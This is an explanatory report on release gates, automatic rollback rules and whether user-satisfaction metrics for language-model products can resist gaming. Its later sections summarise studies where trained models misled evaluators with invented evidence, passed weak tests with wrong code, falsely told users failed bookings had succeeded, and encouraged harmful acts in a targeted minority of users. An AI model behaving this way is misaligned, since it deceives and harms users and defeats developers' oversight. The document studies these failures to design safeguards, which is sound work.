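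Lee and colleagues used this criterion to label runs, and it would be slow as a live rule. In one run, accuracy was 87.8% at step 400, 76.0% at step 600 and 65.4% at step 800, so it could fall another ten points during a 200-step wait to confirm the drop. During training, the wait wastes computing time, but the developer still has the earlier version. After launch, users would receive the worse answers throughout the wait. Lee and colleagues' own remedy automatically reduces the bonus for brevity when accuracy drops, which is milder than stopping.

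An older approach puts an upper limit on the reward. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) define a proxy point as the value of a reward beyond which increasing it further lowers true quality. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a dialogue, with one reward for wording close to a reference reply and another for matching its intent. An average of other text-quality metrics, used in place of human ratings, rose and then fell as either reward increased.

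Once the developers know the proxy points, one version of the method trains the model to solve

$$\min_\pi\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i(\pi) = \theta_i \;\text{ for every reward } i$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $V_i$ is the expected total of reward $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its proxy point. The training algorithm raises the weight of a reward that is below its proxy point and lowers the weight of one that is above it. Finding the proxy points requires measurements of true quality, either across several training runs or at intervals during a single run. The best combination of the two rewards also differed from the two separate proxy points, so a limit that works for one reward may be wrong once developers add another.

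For a live product, proxy points suggest setting an upper reward threshold that triggers an alarm. If a new model earns a higher reward than any model whose user satisfaction the company has measured, the company has no evidence that the extra reward reflects greater satisfaction and should test the model for longer.

### Rules that block a release

Han and colleagues at Meta propose a release gate, a set of tests that a new model must pass before launch. The gate would combine predicted Love reactions with checks of other qualities, such as helpfulness and safety, because the predicted reactions mainly capture a positive tone. They don't give a limit for any of these checks, although the limits would determine whether a model passes.

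Their aggressive version had the most predicted and actual Love reactions, so only the other checks could have blocked it. If Meta had blocked any version whose helpfulness score implied that people would prefer the baseline's answer more than 54% of the time, the moderate version would have passed, at 52%, and the aggressive one would have failed, at 56%. But this limit was chosen after seeing the results, so it is weak evidence that the same limit would work for other versions. The gate also works only for signals that a model can predict, and Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict.

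Cursor blocks a new version of its coding model if tests show significant regressions, but Jackson and colleagues don't define "significant". At one version every five hours, Cursor would test 144 versions a month, and small losses could add up if it compared each version only with the previous one. A loss of 0.1% per version is far too small to detect, but 144 such losses would lower a score by 13%. Also comparing each version with a fixed one from a month earlier would reveal this decline.

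OpenAI has committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when an A/B test looks good. This amounts to a veto with no numerical threshold. Before the flattering GPT-4o update, the company's blocking safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while its tests for hallucination and deception were used more to track progress. A veto is the only rule discussed here that could have stopped that update, because the metrics looked good. But testers will also have vague doubts about many harmless releases, and employees under pressure to launch can easily dismiss those doubts. The company has to decide before the results arrive who may use the veto and who, if anyone, may overrule it.

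Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, sets release thresholds for a marketing assistant built on language models. A new build must complete at least 80% of test tasks, keep track of earlier conversation in 90% of research tests, pass 95% of safety tests, and cite evidence in 80% of the answers that need it. At least 95% of responses must arrive within 15 seconds. The gate promotes the build if every measure meets its target and rejects it if any measure falls below 70% of its target. Otherwise, it holds the build for a person to examine.

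In 38 test runs over four weeks, the gate rejected two builds, both because too few answers cited evidence. Without the evidence measure, the gate would have promoted both. Some limits are lenient, since the safety pass rate can drop from 95% to 67% before rejection becomes automatic. Maiorano calls the rejection a rollback, but it happens before release and doesn't use any reactions from live users.

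A stricter rollback rule can make sense before release. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly fine-tunes small models and undoes changes that make them worse. In one case, training on 17 examples aimed at two remaining errors lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 98.5%, and the system went back to the earlier version instead of adding more data to compensate. On a small test, a drop that small could be due to chance, but undoing a change before release wastes only some training.

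### Rules for a partial launch

In a canary release, a company gives a new version to a small, randomly chosen group of users before everyone else. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes how streaming companies use canary releases. If the new version performs worse, for example by causing more errors, the company halts the release and returns to the previous version.

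Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report two cases at Netflix. In one, a sequential test took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. In the other, a bug stopped some videos from playing, and the test detected the drop in successful starts in about 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. The system alerted developers, but the paper doesn't describe an automatic rollback.

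A satisfaction test can't be this fast, because users rate few answers, whereas Netflix receives a constant stream of playback events. Two features of the method would still be useful. It compares whole distributions instead of averages, so it can detect a version that is much slower for a few people. Its second stopping rule ends the test once the data show that any difference is smaller than a limit the developers chose. This is useful because an ordinary test that finds no significant fall may simply have too little data.

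Vendors now sell software that automatically reverts changes to language-model products. Brahmbhatt (2025), in *Catch and revert AI failures in production (automatically)*, describes one such tool from LaunchDarkly, where he is a director of product marketing. The customer releases a new model or prompt to 5%, 10% and then 50% of users and sets limits on success rate, delay or user feedback. If the success rate drops below 90%, for instance, the software halts or reverses the rollout.

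In Brahmbhatt's hypothetical example, delays jump at a busy hour after 25% of users have received the new model, and the software halts the rollout. He writes that users never see the problem, but a quarter of them would already be using the slower model. A fixed limit on delays also can't distinguish a slow model from busy servers, whereas a comparison with users on the old model at the same hour could. This is a vendor's proposal, and Brahmbhatt gives no data on how often the automatic reverts are correct.

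*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for changes to prompts. The company tests the new prompt on 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and rolls it back immediately if user satisfaction, or the share of answers that meet set requirements, declines. This is closer to the paired check than most rules because it tracks both user satisfaction and an automated measure, but it sets no minimum decline for triggering a rollback.

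Automatic rollback exists in other machine-learning products. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes an industrial system that gradually changes the input data of prediction models and can pause or reverse the change when a metric crosses a safety limit. Reversal takes effect immediately because it only changes a configuration and requires no retraining.

A rollback limit also determines how much harm will go unnoticed. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) reports a test with robot skills in which the system restored an earlier version if the reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three deployed rewards. In one run, the researchers introduced faults that lowered the reward by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, and none triggered a rollback. Because the baseline moves, small drops can also accumulate. If the reward starts at 100 and two versions in a row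 score 86, the median becomes 86, and a version that scores 74 is then acceptable. The reward may not fall at all in reward collapse, so a product would need a similar limit on user satisfaction, measured against a fixed baseline.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed rules, which were tested on simple classifiers using streams of data such as electricity and weather records. A retrained model first handles 20% of cases and then all of them, while the old model stays ready. The system reverts to the old model if the new one is less accurate by more than a set margin, if the new one does worse than always guessing the most common answer, if the input data look corrupted, or if the correct answers needed for the comparison don't arrive in time.

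To become permanent, the new model has to do better on the cases that only one of the two models gets right. If the new model alone is right in $n_{\text{new}}$ cases and the old one alone in $n_{\text{old}}$, it must achieve

$$z = \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{old}}}} \ge 1$$

Counts of 60 and 40 give a $z$ of 2, and the system keeps the new model. Counts of 52 and 48 give a $z$ of 0.4, and the system keeps the old one. A company could apply the same formula to blind comparisons by human raters, leaving out ties.

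After a rollback, the system waits before retraining, and the length of the wait depends on the cause. If the data were corrupted, it waits until 200 cases in a row look clean or a time limit expires. If the new model was simply worse, the wait is shorter, and the system can end it early if accuracy drops severely. Waiting keeps the system from repeatedly training on bad data and rolling back the result.

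The experiments don't show that rollback is generally worthwhile. When the penalty for retraining was no larger than the penalty for one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage, and with it rollback, improved the overall result on 11 of 13 streams. At higher retraining penalties, the full set of rules beat three simpler policies on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. Retraining a language model is expensive, so the first result may not apply to language models. But a trial stage delays good updates as well as bad ones in any product, and a company should count that delay as a drawback.

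### How often would these rules raise false alarms?

Suppose a team tests a healthy model once a day, each time on new data and with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Over thirty days, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

Dividing the 5% by 30 solves this but makes each test much less sensitive. The problem remains if the team instead repeats an ordinary test as data accumulates, although the tests are then no longer independent. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons between identical versions and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two ordinary tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, while their sequential test raised none.

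Waiting for several falls in a row can still cause false alarms. If a score varies independently around a constant level, the chance that four readings show three straight falls is one in 24, because the readings are equally likely to come in any of 24 orders and only one of those has three falls. If the score drifts like a random walk, with each step equally likely to go up or down, the chance is one in eight. The table also shows the average number of readings before the first false alarm.

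| Falls in a row | Chance, independent noise | Readings until a false alarm | Chance, random walk | Readings until a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 8 | 1 in 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 in 24 | 30 | 1 in 8 | 15 |
| 4 | 1 in 120 | 144 | 1 in 16 | 31 |

A team that rolled back after three daily falls in a row would therefore do so needlessly about once a month, or once every two weeks if the score drifts. EvalStop can use two falls because the healthy runs in its simulator keep improving, so consecutive falls are rare. A released model with fixed weights doesn't keep improving, and if its scores are flat apart from noise, the two-fall rule would raise a false alarm about every eighth reading.

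Rolling back after any decline is even worse. If a new prompt makes no difference, each metric still has about a 50% chance of falling, so at least one of two independent metrics will fall in about three out of four launches. Fixed limits also need a minimum sample size. If a model's true success rate is 92%, its measured rate will fall below a 90% limit about 18% of the time with 100 responses, but only about 1% of the time with 1,000.

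Alarms about releases have the same weakness as flags on single answers, because real failures are rare. Suppose 2% of releases have hacked their reward and a company somehow achieves EvalStop's published error rates. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.993}{0.02 \times 0.993 + 0.98 \times 0.015} \approx 57\%$$

In 1,000 releases, the company would catch about 20 hacked models and wrongly stop 15 healthy ones. With a false-positive rate of 2.3%, which seems to apply to healthy RLHF runs, it would wrongly stop 23 healthy ones, and fewer than half of the alarms would be correct.

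### What a rollback costs

A false alarm matters more when acting on it is slow or harmful. A rollback can take a day, as OpenAI's did, and it removes whatever the update improved. If the update fixed a security or safety problem, returning to the old model brings that problem back.

Some users will have become attached to the withdrawn version. OpenAI saw this attachment when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and users may react the same way to a rollback. Those who preferred a flattering model may give the restored one low ratings, which an automatic monitor could mistake for a new failure. Other users will have rewritten their prompts or built software around the withdrawn version, and the rollback will break some of that work.

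Rolling back also creates a problem for a company that trains on live interactions, as Cursor does. Its most recent data then come from the withdrawn model, and training on another version's data makes over-optimisation more likely.

### Choosing between a revert, a freeze and a person

An automatic revert only saves the time that a person would take to decide. If $p$ is the probability that the alarm is right, $H$ the harm that a bad model would do in that time, and $C$ the cost of an unnecessary rollback, an automatic revert is worthwhile when

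$$p\,H > (1-p)\,C$$

With $p$ at 57%, $H$ has to be more than about three-quarters of $C$. If someone can review the evidence within an hour, $H$ is only the harm done in that hour, and in a canary release that harm reaches only a few users. It also helps to keep the old model running, because saving an hour on the decision makes little difference if the switch takes a day.

Automatic rollback therefore suits faults that are large, quick to measure and hard to mistake for anything else, such as failed requests, answers that are cut off, or a severe drop in satisfaction compared with the holdback group. The old model also has to be safe to restore.

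A freeze, which stops the new model from reaching more users, is better than a full rollback when the reward and satisfaction disagree by a moderate amount, because such a gap has many possible causes and a freeze does little harm beyond delaying the rollout. It also lets the comparison between the two models continue, while a full rollback ends it. But a freeze doesn't protect people who already have the new model, so it is useful early in a rollout and does almost nothing once everyone has been switched over.

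A person has to make some decisions from the start. Serious harm may be too rare to affect any average. Satisfaction may fall because the company deliberately made the model less flattering or more cautious, in which case an automatic rollback would undo the improvement. A person also has to decide what to do when every metric looks good but experienced testers still object.

### An illustrative rule

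The rule below is invented and untested. It assumes a chatbot with two million weekly users, of whom 80% are satisfied with the old model. Once a week, the service asks each user whether an answer helped, and 15% reply.

| Part of the rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Groups | A random 5% of users get the new model. Another 5% form the holdback group. |
| Reward signal | A frozen reward model compares both models' answers to the same 2,000 recent prompts. A win rate above 55% for the new model counts as a rise. |
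| Satisfaction signal | The difference between the groups in the share of users who say the answer helped, with a 95% confidence sequence. |
| Guardrail metrics | Failed or cut-off answers, the share of requests the model attempts, the survey response rate, and confirmed reports of serious harm. |
| Window | Daily checks on all data since launch. At least seven days at 5% of users, then seven at 25%, then everyone except the holdback group, which stays for four more weeks. |
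| Minimum sample | 2,000 survey replies per group before an automatic revert based on satisfaction, and 15,000 before a wider release. |
| Revert automatically | The whole satisfaction interval is below −2 percentage points, or the data show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is more than double the holdback group's. |
| Freeze and call a person | The whole satisfaction interval is below zero, or the reward has risen and satisfaction is at least 1 point lower after 15,000 replies per group. Also after one confirmed report of serious harm, a clear change in another guardrail metric, or a loss of data. |
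| Release more widely | The whole satisfaction interval is above −2 points, no condition for a freeze applies, and no tester has used a veto. |
| Human override | One authorised person can freeze or revert at any time. Cancelling a freeze, a veto or an automatic revert takes two people and a written reason. |

Each group has 100,000 users, so collecting 15,000 replies takes a week. With a common type of confidence sequence, the interval then extends about 1.4 points either side of the estimate, and an automatic revert requires a measured drop of about 3.4 points. After only 2,000 replies, the interval extends about 4.5 points either side, and a revert requires a measured drop of about 6.5 points. If the new model is as good as the old one, it has roughly a 90% chance of meeting the satisfaction condition for wider release after the first week.

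The reward affects only the threshold for a freeze. A one-point drop in satisfaction isn't convincing on its own, but it deserves investigation if the reward model scores the new answers clearly higher. If nothing has changed, a single check at 15,000 replies will show a drop that large about 1.5% of the time. Chance will almost never cause an automatic revert based on satisfaction, but survey bias could. For example, the new model's answers might prompt more unhappy users to reply, which is why the response rate is one of the guardrail metrics.

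The table includes the share of requests attempted because Cursor's model asked questions to avoid risky edits. The rules include a veto because a flattering model could pass every numerical test in the table. If a release is meant to reduce flattery or make the model refuse more harmful requests, the team should turn off the automatic revert based on satisfaction before launch and have a person decide whether to revert. After any revert, the company should keep the model out of service until someone has identified the cause, then restart the rollout at 5%.

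## Can any metric resist being gamed?

The rollback rule above uses a user survey to catch a misleading reward, and it keeps a human veto in case the survey is also misleading. A company could drop the veto if it had a metric that nobody could raise without serving users better. In theory such metrics hardly exist, and in experiments language models have won people's approval without giving better answers.

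### When a proxy is unhackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make behaviour worse. They describe behaviour as a policy, a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation. A chatbot's policy gives the probability of every possible reply to every prompt. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

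$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values the three rooms equally. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because the robot can't earn more by cleaning fewer rooms. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable. By switching from the bedroom and kitchen to just the attic, the robot raises its reward from 0 to 1 while cleaning one room instead of two. A proxy can therefore leave some things out, as long as their combined value is no greater than that of the least valuable thing it includes.

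That works because this robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Language models sample their words from learned probabilities, and the result is much more restrictive for policies that can involve chance. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies in exactly the same order as the true reward. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is useless, and finding one that matches the true ranking is as hard as finding the true reward.

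An invented example shows why chance makes such a difference.

| Behaviour of the model | True value to users | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 10 | 10 |
| Always shallow but pleasant | 4 | 6 |
| Always useless | 0 | 0 |
| Careful half the time, useless half the time | 5 | 5 |

The satisfaction score ranks the first three behaviours correctly. But replacing the mixed model in the last row with the shallow one would raise satisfaction from 5 to 6 and lower the true value from 5 to 4. To rank mixtures correctly as well, a proxy has to get the distances between behaviours right, not just their order.

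Restricting the set of policies sometimes helps. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. A company choosing among five finished models is in this position. But the proof doesn't show which proxy is unhackable, and to find out, the company would have to know how the five models really compare, which is what it wanted to learn from the metric.

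The harsh result still holds when policies are restricted to those that come close to the highest possible proxy reward, or to those that are nearly deterministic. It applies to any set that contains some policy and every slight variation of it. The models within a given KL divergence of a starting model normally form such a set, so a KL penalty can limit the damage from a hackable proxy but can't make the proxy unhackable. Combining several metrics into one weighted score doesn't help either, because the total is another proxy.

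Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", since a proxy counts as hackable even if the only harmful change in behaviour is one that training would almost never find. Less strict definitions allow more useful guarantees. Laidlaw and colleagues count a proxy as hackable only if optimising it leaves the model worse than its starting point, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that a reward corrected with feedback is safe in that sense. Skalse and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't show that users' approval will be gamed in practice, but it does mean that a company can't assume approval is safe just because it comes from people.

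### Approval without better answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness separately in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They trained models with 7 billion parameters by ordinary reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena preferences and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

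They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions, and 10 students who could program. Each person judged whether an answer was correct without knowing if it came from the model before or after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements before training | Wrong judgements after training |
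|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote harder-to-read code that passed the evaluators' simple tests despite being partly wrong.

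A check that compared the reward with the evaluators' approval would have shown both rising and raised no alarm. The models were small and weak by current standards, and the evaluators weren't customers. A programmer who uses a faulty program for a week will discover bugs that a ten-minute review misses. But the evaluators were looking for errors and had a financial reason to find them, unlike most chatbot users who rate a response.

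### Manipulating a susceptible minority

Feedback from users can be easier to game than feedback from paid evaluators, because a chatbot usually knows something about the user it is talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's latest responses, then trained the model to produce more of what had earned a thumbs-up. The model had already had safety training, and at first it behaved well in nearly all the simulated situations.

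Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them.

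Most real users wouldn't reward that encouragement, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who would. When only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else proper advice. If every susceptible user went from a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up, the overall thumbs-up rate would rise by two percentage points, which would please most product teams.

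The users in these experiments were language models following instructions, so the results can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic. But the 2% result shows that even rare harmful feedback can affect training if the model can tell who will give it. Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

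### People's taste for agreement

Experiments with real people have found a milder form of the problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both in hypothetical chats and in live conversations. They trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. An update that makes a chatbot more flattering could therefore raise both its ratings and its return visits, and a company that checked one against the other would find no discrepancy.

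People like flattery only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people judge responses to personal and workplace conflicts, written at five levels from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings were highest for neutral or affirming responses and lower for critical or openly sycophantic ones. In most conditions, people didn't find the strongest flattery any warmer. User ratings may therefore offer some protection against an extremely flattering model, but training on them would still push a critical model towards the amount of validation people like best, which may not be what serves them best.

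*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, and three told to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. Benchmarks measured each version's general knowledge and how often it still gave the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated it out of 5.

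| Version | General-knowledge accuracy | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

In this study, the model version that best resisted pressure satisfied people least. Among the other three, accuracy under pressure ranged from 8.7% to 59.6%, but satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the ordinary version and either sycophantic one. Satisfaction therefore couldn't be used to identify the least reliable version.

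This doesn't prove that people prefer wrong answers, because the discussions had no right answers and the accuracy figures come from other tasks. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how readily it agreed, so participants may have disliked the objective version's tone. If so, developers could make an accurate model more popular by making it more tactful. But they can't tell from a rating alone whether people are objecting to a model's tone or its accuracy.

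### Ratings of potentially disempowering conversations

The closest evidence from a live product comes from Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Claude that had "disempowerment potential", meaning they could leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions that ought to reflect their own values. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, or wrote complete romantic messages for them and told them when to send them. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample.

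Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, of all three kinds, got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it doesn't seem to arise because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code.

Ratings differed when there were signs of actual harm. When users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted moral judgements that weren't really theirs, the thumbs-up rate was well below average. Users often expressed regret in these conversations, such as "it wasn't me" from people who had sent messages Claude drafted. But when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, the rate was above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

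These correlations cover only people who chose to rate, and the automated classifier that identified the conversations makes mistakes. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful response. Still, a company that trained on these thumbs ratings without any other safeguard would reward a kind of conversation that some users later regretted.

### Choosing a release is also optimisation

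A company may keep user satisfaction out of training and use it only in A/B tests. That avoids the most direct route to gaming, but the company still optimises the metric whenever it releases the version that scores best.

A fault can raise a metric even if no model was trained on that metric. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in a Bing experiment that showed people very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again to find what they wanted, and revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the advertisements looked more useful beside bad results. A company that chose releases by those two metrics would have kept the bug.

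The number of queries per user is a product of two things:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{user}} = \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}$$

A worse search engine can increase queries per session, because each task takes more attempts. People who find what they need should come back more often, so Kohavi and colleagues favoured sessions per user as a measure of success. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's messages per conversation and conversations per user, although a chatbot can also bring people back by making them dependent on it.

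Best-of-n sampling gives a way to estimate how strongly selection optimises a metric. The KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary answers is at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Keeping the best of n answers can make an answer at most n times as likely, which accounts for the $\ln n$ term. The formula then subtracts from this because only the highest-scoring answers gain that much. The limit is about 1.4 for n = 10 and about 3.6 for n = 100.

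Choosing the best of ten candidate models is only analogous to this. The formula assumes ten independent draws from one source, whereas engineers build related candidates and learn from earlier results. The 1.4 also describes how unusual the chosen candidate is among those the team might have built, not how far its answers have moved from its predecessor's, so it isn't comparable to the KL values in training experiments.

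Within those limits, the analogy is still useful. Suppose one candidate in a hundred has a fault that users enjoy, and a faulty candidate always wins the A/B test. A team that releases a single candidate without comparing has a 1% chance of releasing the fault, but if it picks the best of ten, the chance is almost 10%. Over twelve rounds of picking the best of ten, with each new set built from the last winner, the total KL divergence could reach about 17 nats.

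Selecting responses with a reasonably good metric can also do little harm. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select among them. Although users apparently like disempowering answers, choosing from larger sets with this model neither raised nor lowered their share by much.

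### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor are more hopeful, since they expect real users to expose a model that cheats. They treat each attempted hack as a bug report. They also expect user feedback to become more informative as coding agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result rather than a single edit, though they will return less often.

This argument holds if users notice the fault and dislike it, and if the company counts their reaction. Programming is a favourable case because code that doesn't run annoys people quickly. Yet the programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained, and the people who rated Claude's conversations often liked the risky ones. Cursor's case of needless clarifying questions didn't meet the last condition, because the reward didn't count the work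 the model had avoided.

The strongest numerical evidence for user signals comes from a video recommender. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform whose two apps have 400 million daily users. Its developers trained one version with a reward model and another with rewards from users' behaviour, and tested both against the previous system. They consider time spent in the app the most important metric. The results on the main app included the following:

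| Change from the previous system | Trained with a reward model | Trained with user signals |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% |

On both this app and Kuaishou Lite, the platform's other app, the user signals did better on time spent, while the reward model did better on likes, follows, comments, saved videos and forwards.

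The design of the user reward explains much of this. The developers compared how long a person watched a video with how long the same person had watched others of similar length, and rewarded the top quarter. An explicit "dislike" counted as negative. Comparing videos of similar length removes the obvious way to game the reward by recommending longer ones. But the reward still came mainly from watching time, so it isn't surprising that it did best on time spent in the app. The reward model, which combined several goals, did better on the other measures.

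These results show that optimizing for user signals can improve what those signals measure in a large live product, but not that people were more satisfied, since they weren't asked. The advantage in time spent was only 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points. In a later one-week test, the finished system, trained only on user signals, raised time in the main app by 0.467%, but raised a measure of whether users stayed active over seven days by only 0.069%. Retention may respond more slowly, but in that week it improved much less than time spent, which is closer to the reward.

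Another test sent all requests from a small group of users to the new system. Likes, comments and similar measures rose by 9.6% to 29.2%, while views of "cold-start" videos, which have little viewing history, fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. Few viewers would complain about videos they never saw, but the creators of those videos lost much of their audience. User signals can't measure effects on people other than the users, or the loss of options that users don't know they missed.

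### What the remedies cost and how they fail

If no metric is safe on its own, a company has to make gaming harder and mistakes easier to find. No study appears to have compared the following remedies on a live chatbot, so the evidence for each is indirect.

| Remedy | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out metrics, used neither for training nor for choosing releases | The company can't use a good measure to improve the product | The metric doesn't cover the fault, or staff gradually start choosing releases by it |
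| Several guardrail metrics | More data, more false alarms and delayed releases | The harm falls outside all of them, or they share a blind spot |
| Delayed outcomes, such as regret or continued use after a month | Weeks of waiting while people use the new model | Users never discover the harm, or they stay because they have become dependent |
| Rotating audits with new prompts and samples | Constant work to write tests, and results that are hard to compare over time | The fault is too rare for the sample, or each audit repeats the same assumptions |
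| Expert review | Skilled people's time | The experts are rushed, persuaded or overruled |

A held-out metric is useful only if it measures the right thing. Williams and colleagues ran their manipulative models on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often hardly changed. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original model. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the scores but barely reduced the manipulation, so a company might have concluded it had fixed the problem. The general-knowledge test in Naveed and Fain's study was also uninformative, because all four versions scored within 1.4 points of one another.

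Blocking releases that fail a held-out metric is a form of selection, but it can be weak. If 90% of candidates would pass a test, releasing only those that pass corresponds to a KL divergence of $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.1, compared with 1.4 for choosing the best of ten. This comparison rests on the same analogy as before, but it suggests that a company that wants a metric to stay informative should use it to reject clearly bad releases rather than to rank the good ones.

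Using the check in training is even riskier. Williams and colleagues used a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder to detect.

Guardrails work best when they cover different kinds of harm. Ratings, intention to return and trust all rose with sycophancy in the 2025 experiments, so three guardrails based on them would have given a company little more protection than one. Kuaishou's developers also tracked cold-start views, so they noticed a loss that viewers had no reason to report. But each added guardrail makes false alarms more likely.

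Measuring delayed outcomes can correct some misleading ratings. Ratings were below average where users showed signs of regret, which suggests that asking people a week later, "Are you glad you followed this advice?", would reveal harm that an immediate thumbs-up or thumbs-down misses. The question wouldn't reveal false beliefs that users still hold. A company that releases a new version every few hours would also have replaced the model many times before the answers arrived. It could keep a small group of users on one fixed version for a month, but they would miss the improvements made during that time.

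Rotating audits make it harder for developers to tune a model to a known test. To keep the results comparable, auditors can reuse some prompts from the previous round and replace the rest. Audits can still miss rare faults. If a fault affects one conversation in a thousand, a random sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of containing a case, and auditors need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. They can improve their chances by sampling more conversations with people who seem vulnerable, since a manipulative model would target them. Test prompts would miss the behaviour altogether if they lacked the cues that trigger it. Reading users' conversations intrudes on their privacy, so Sharma and colleagues used automated summaries instead of reading them without permission.

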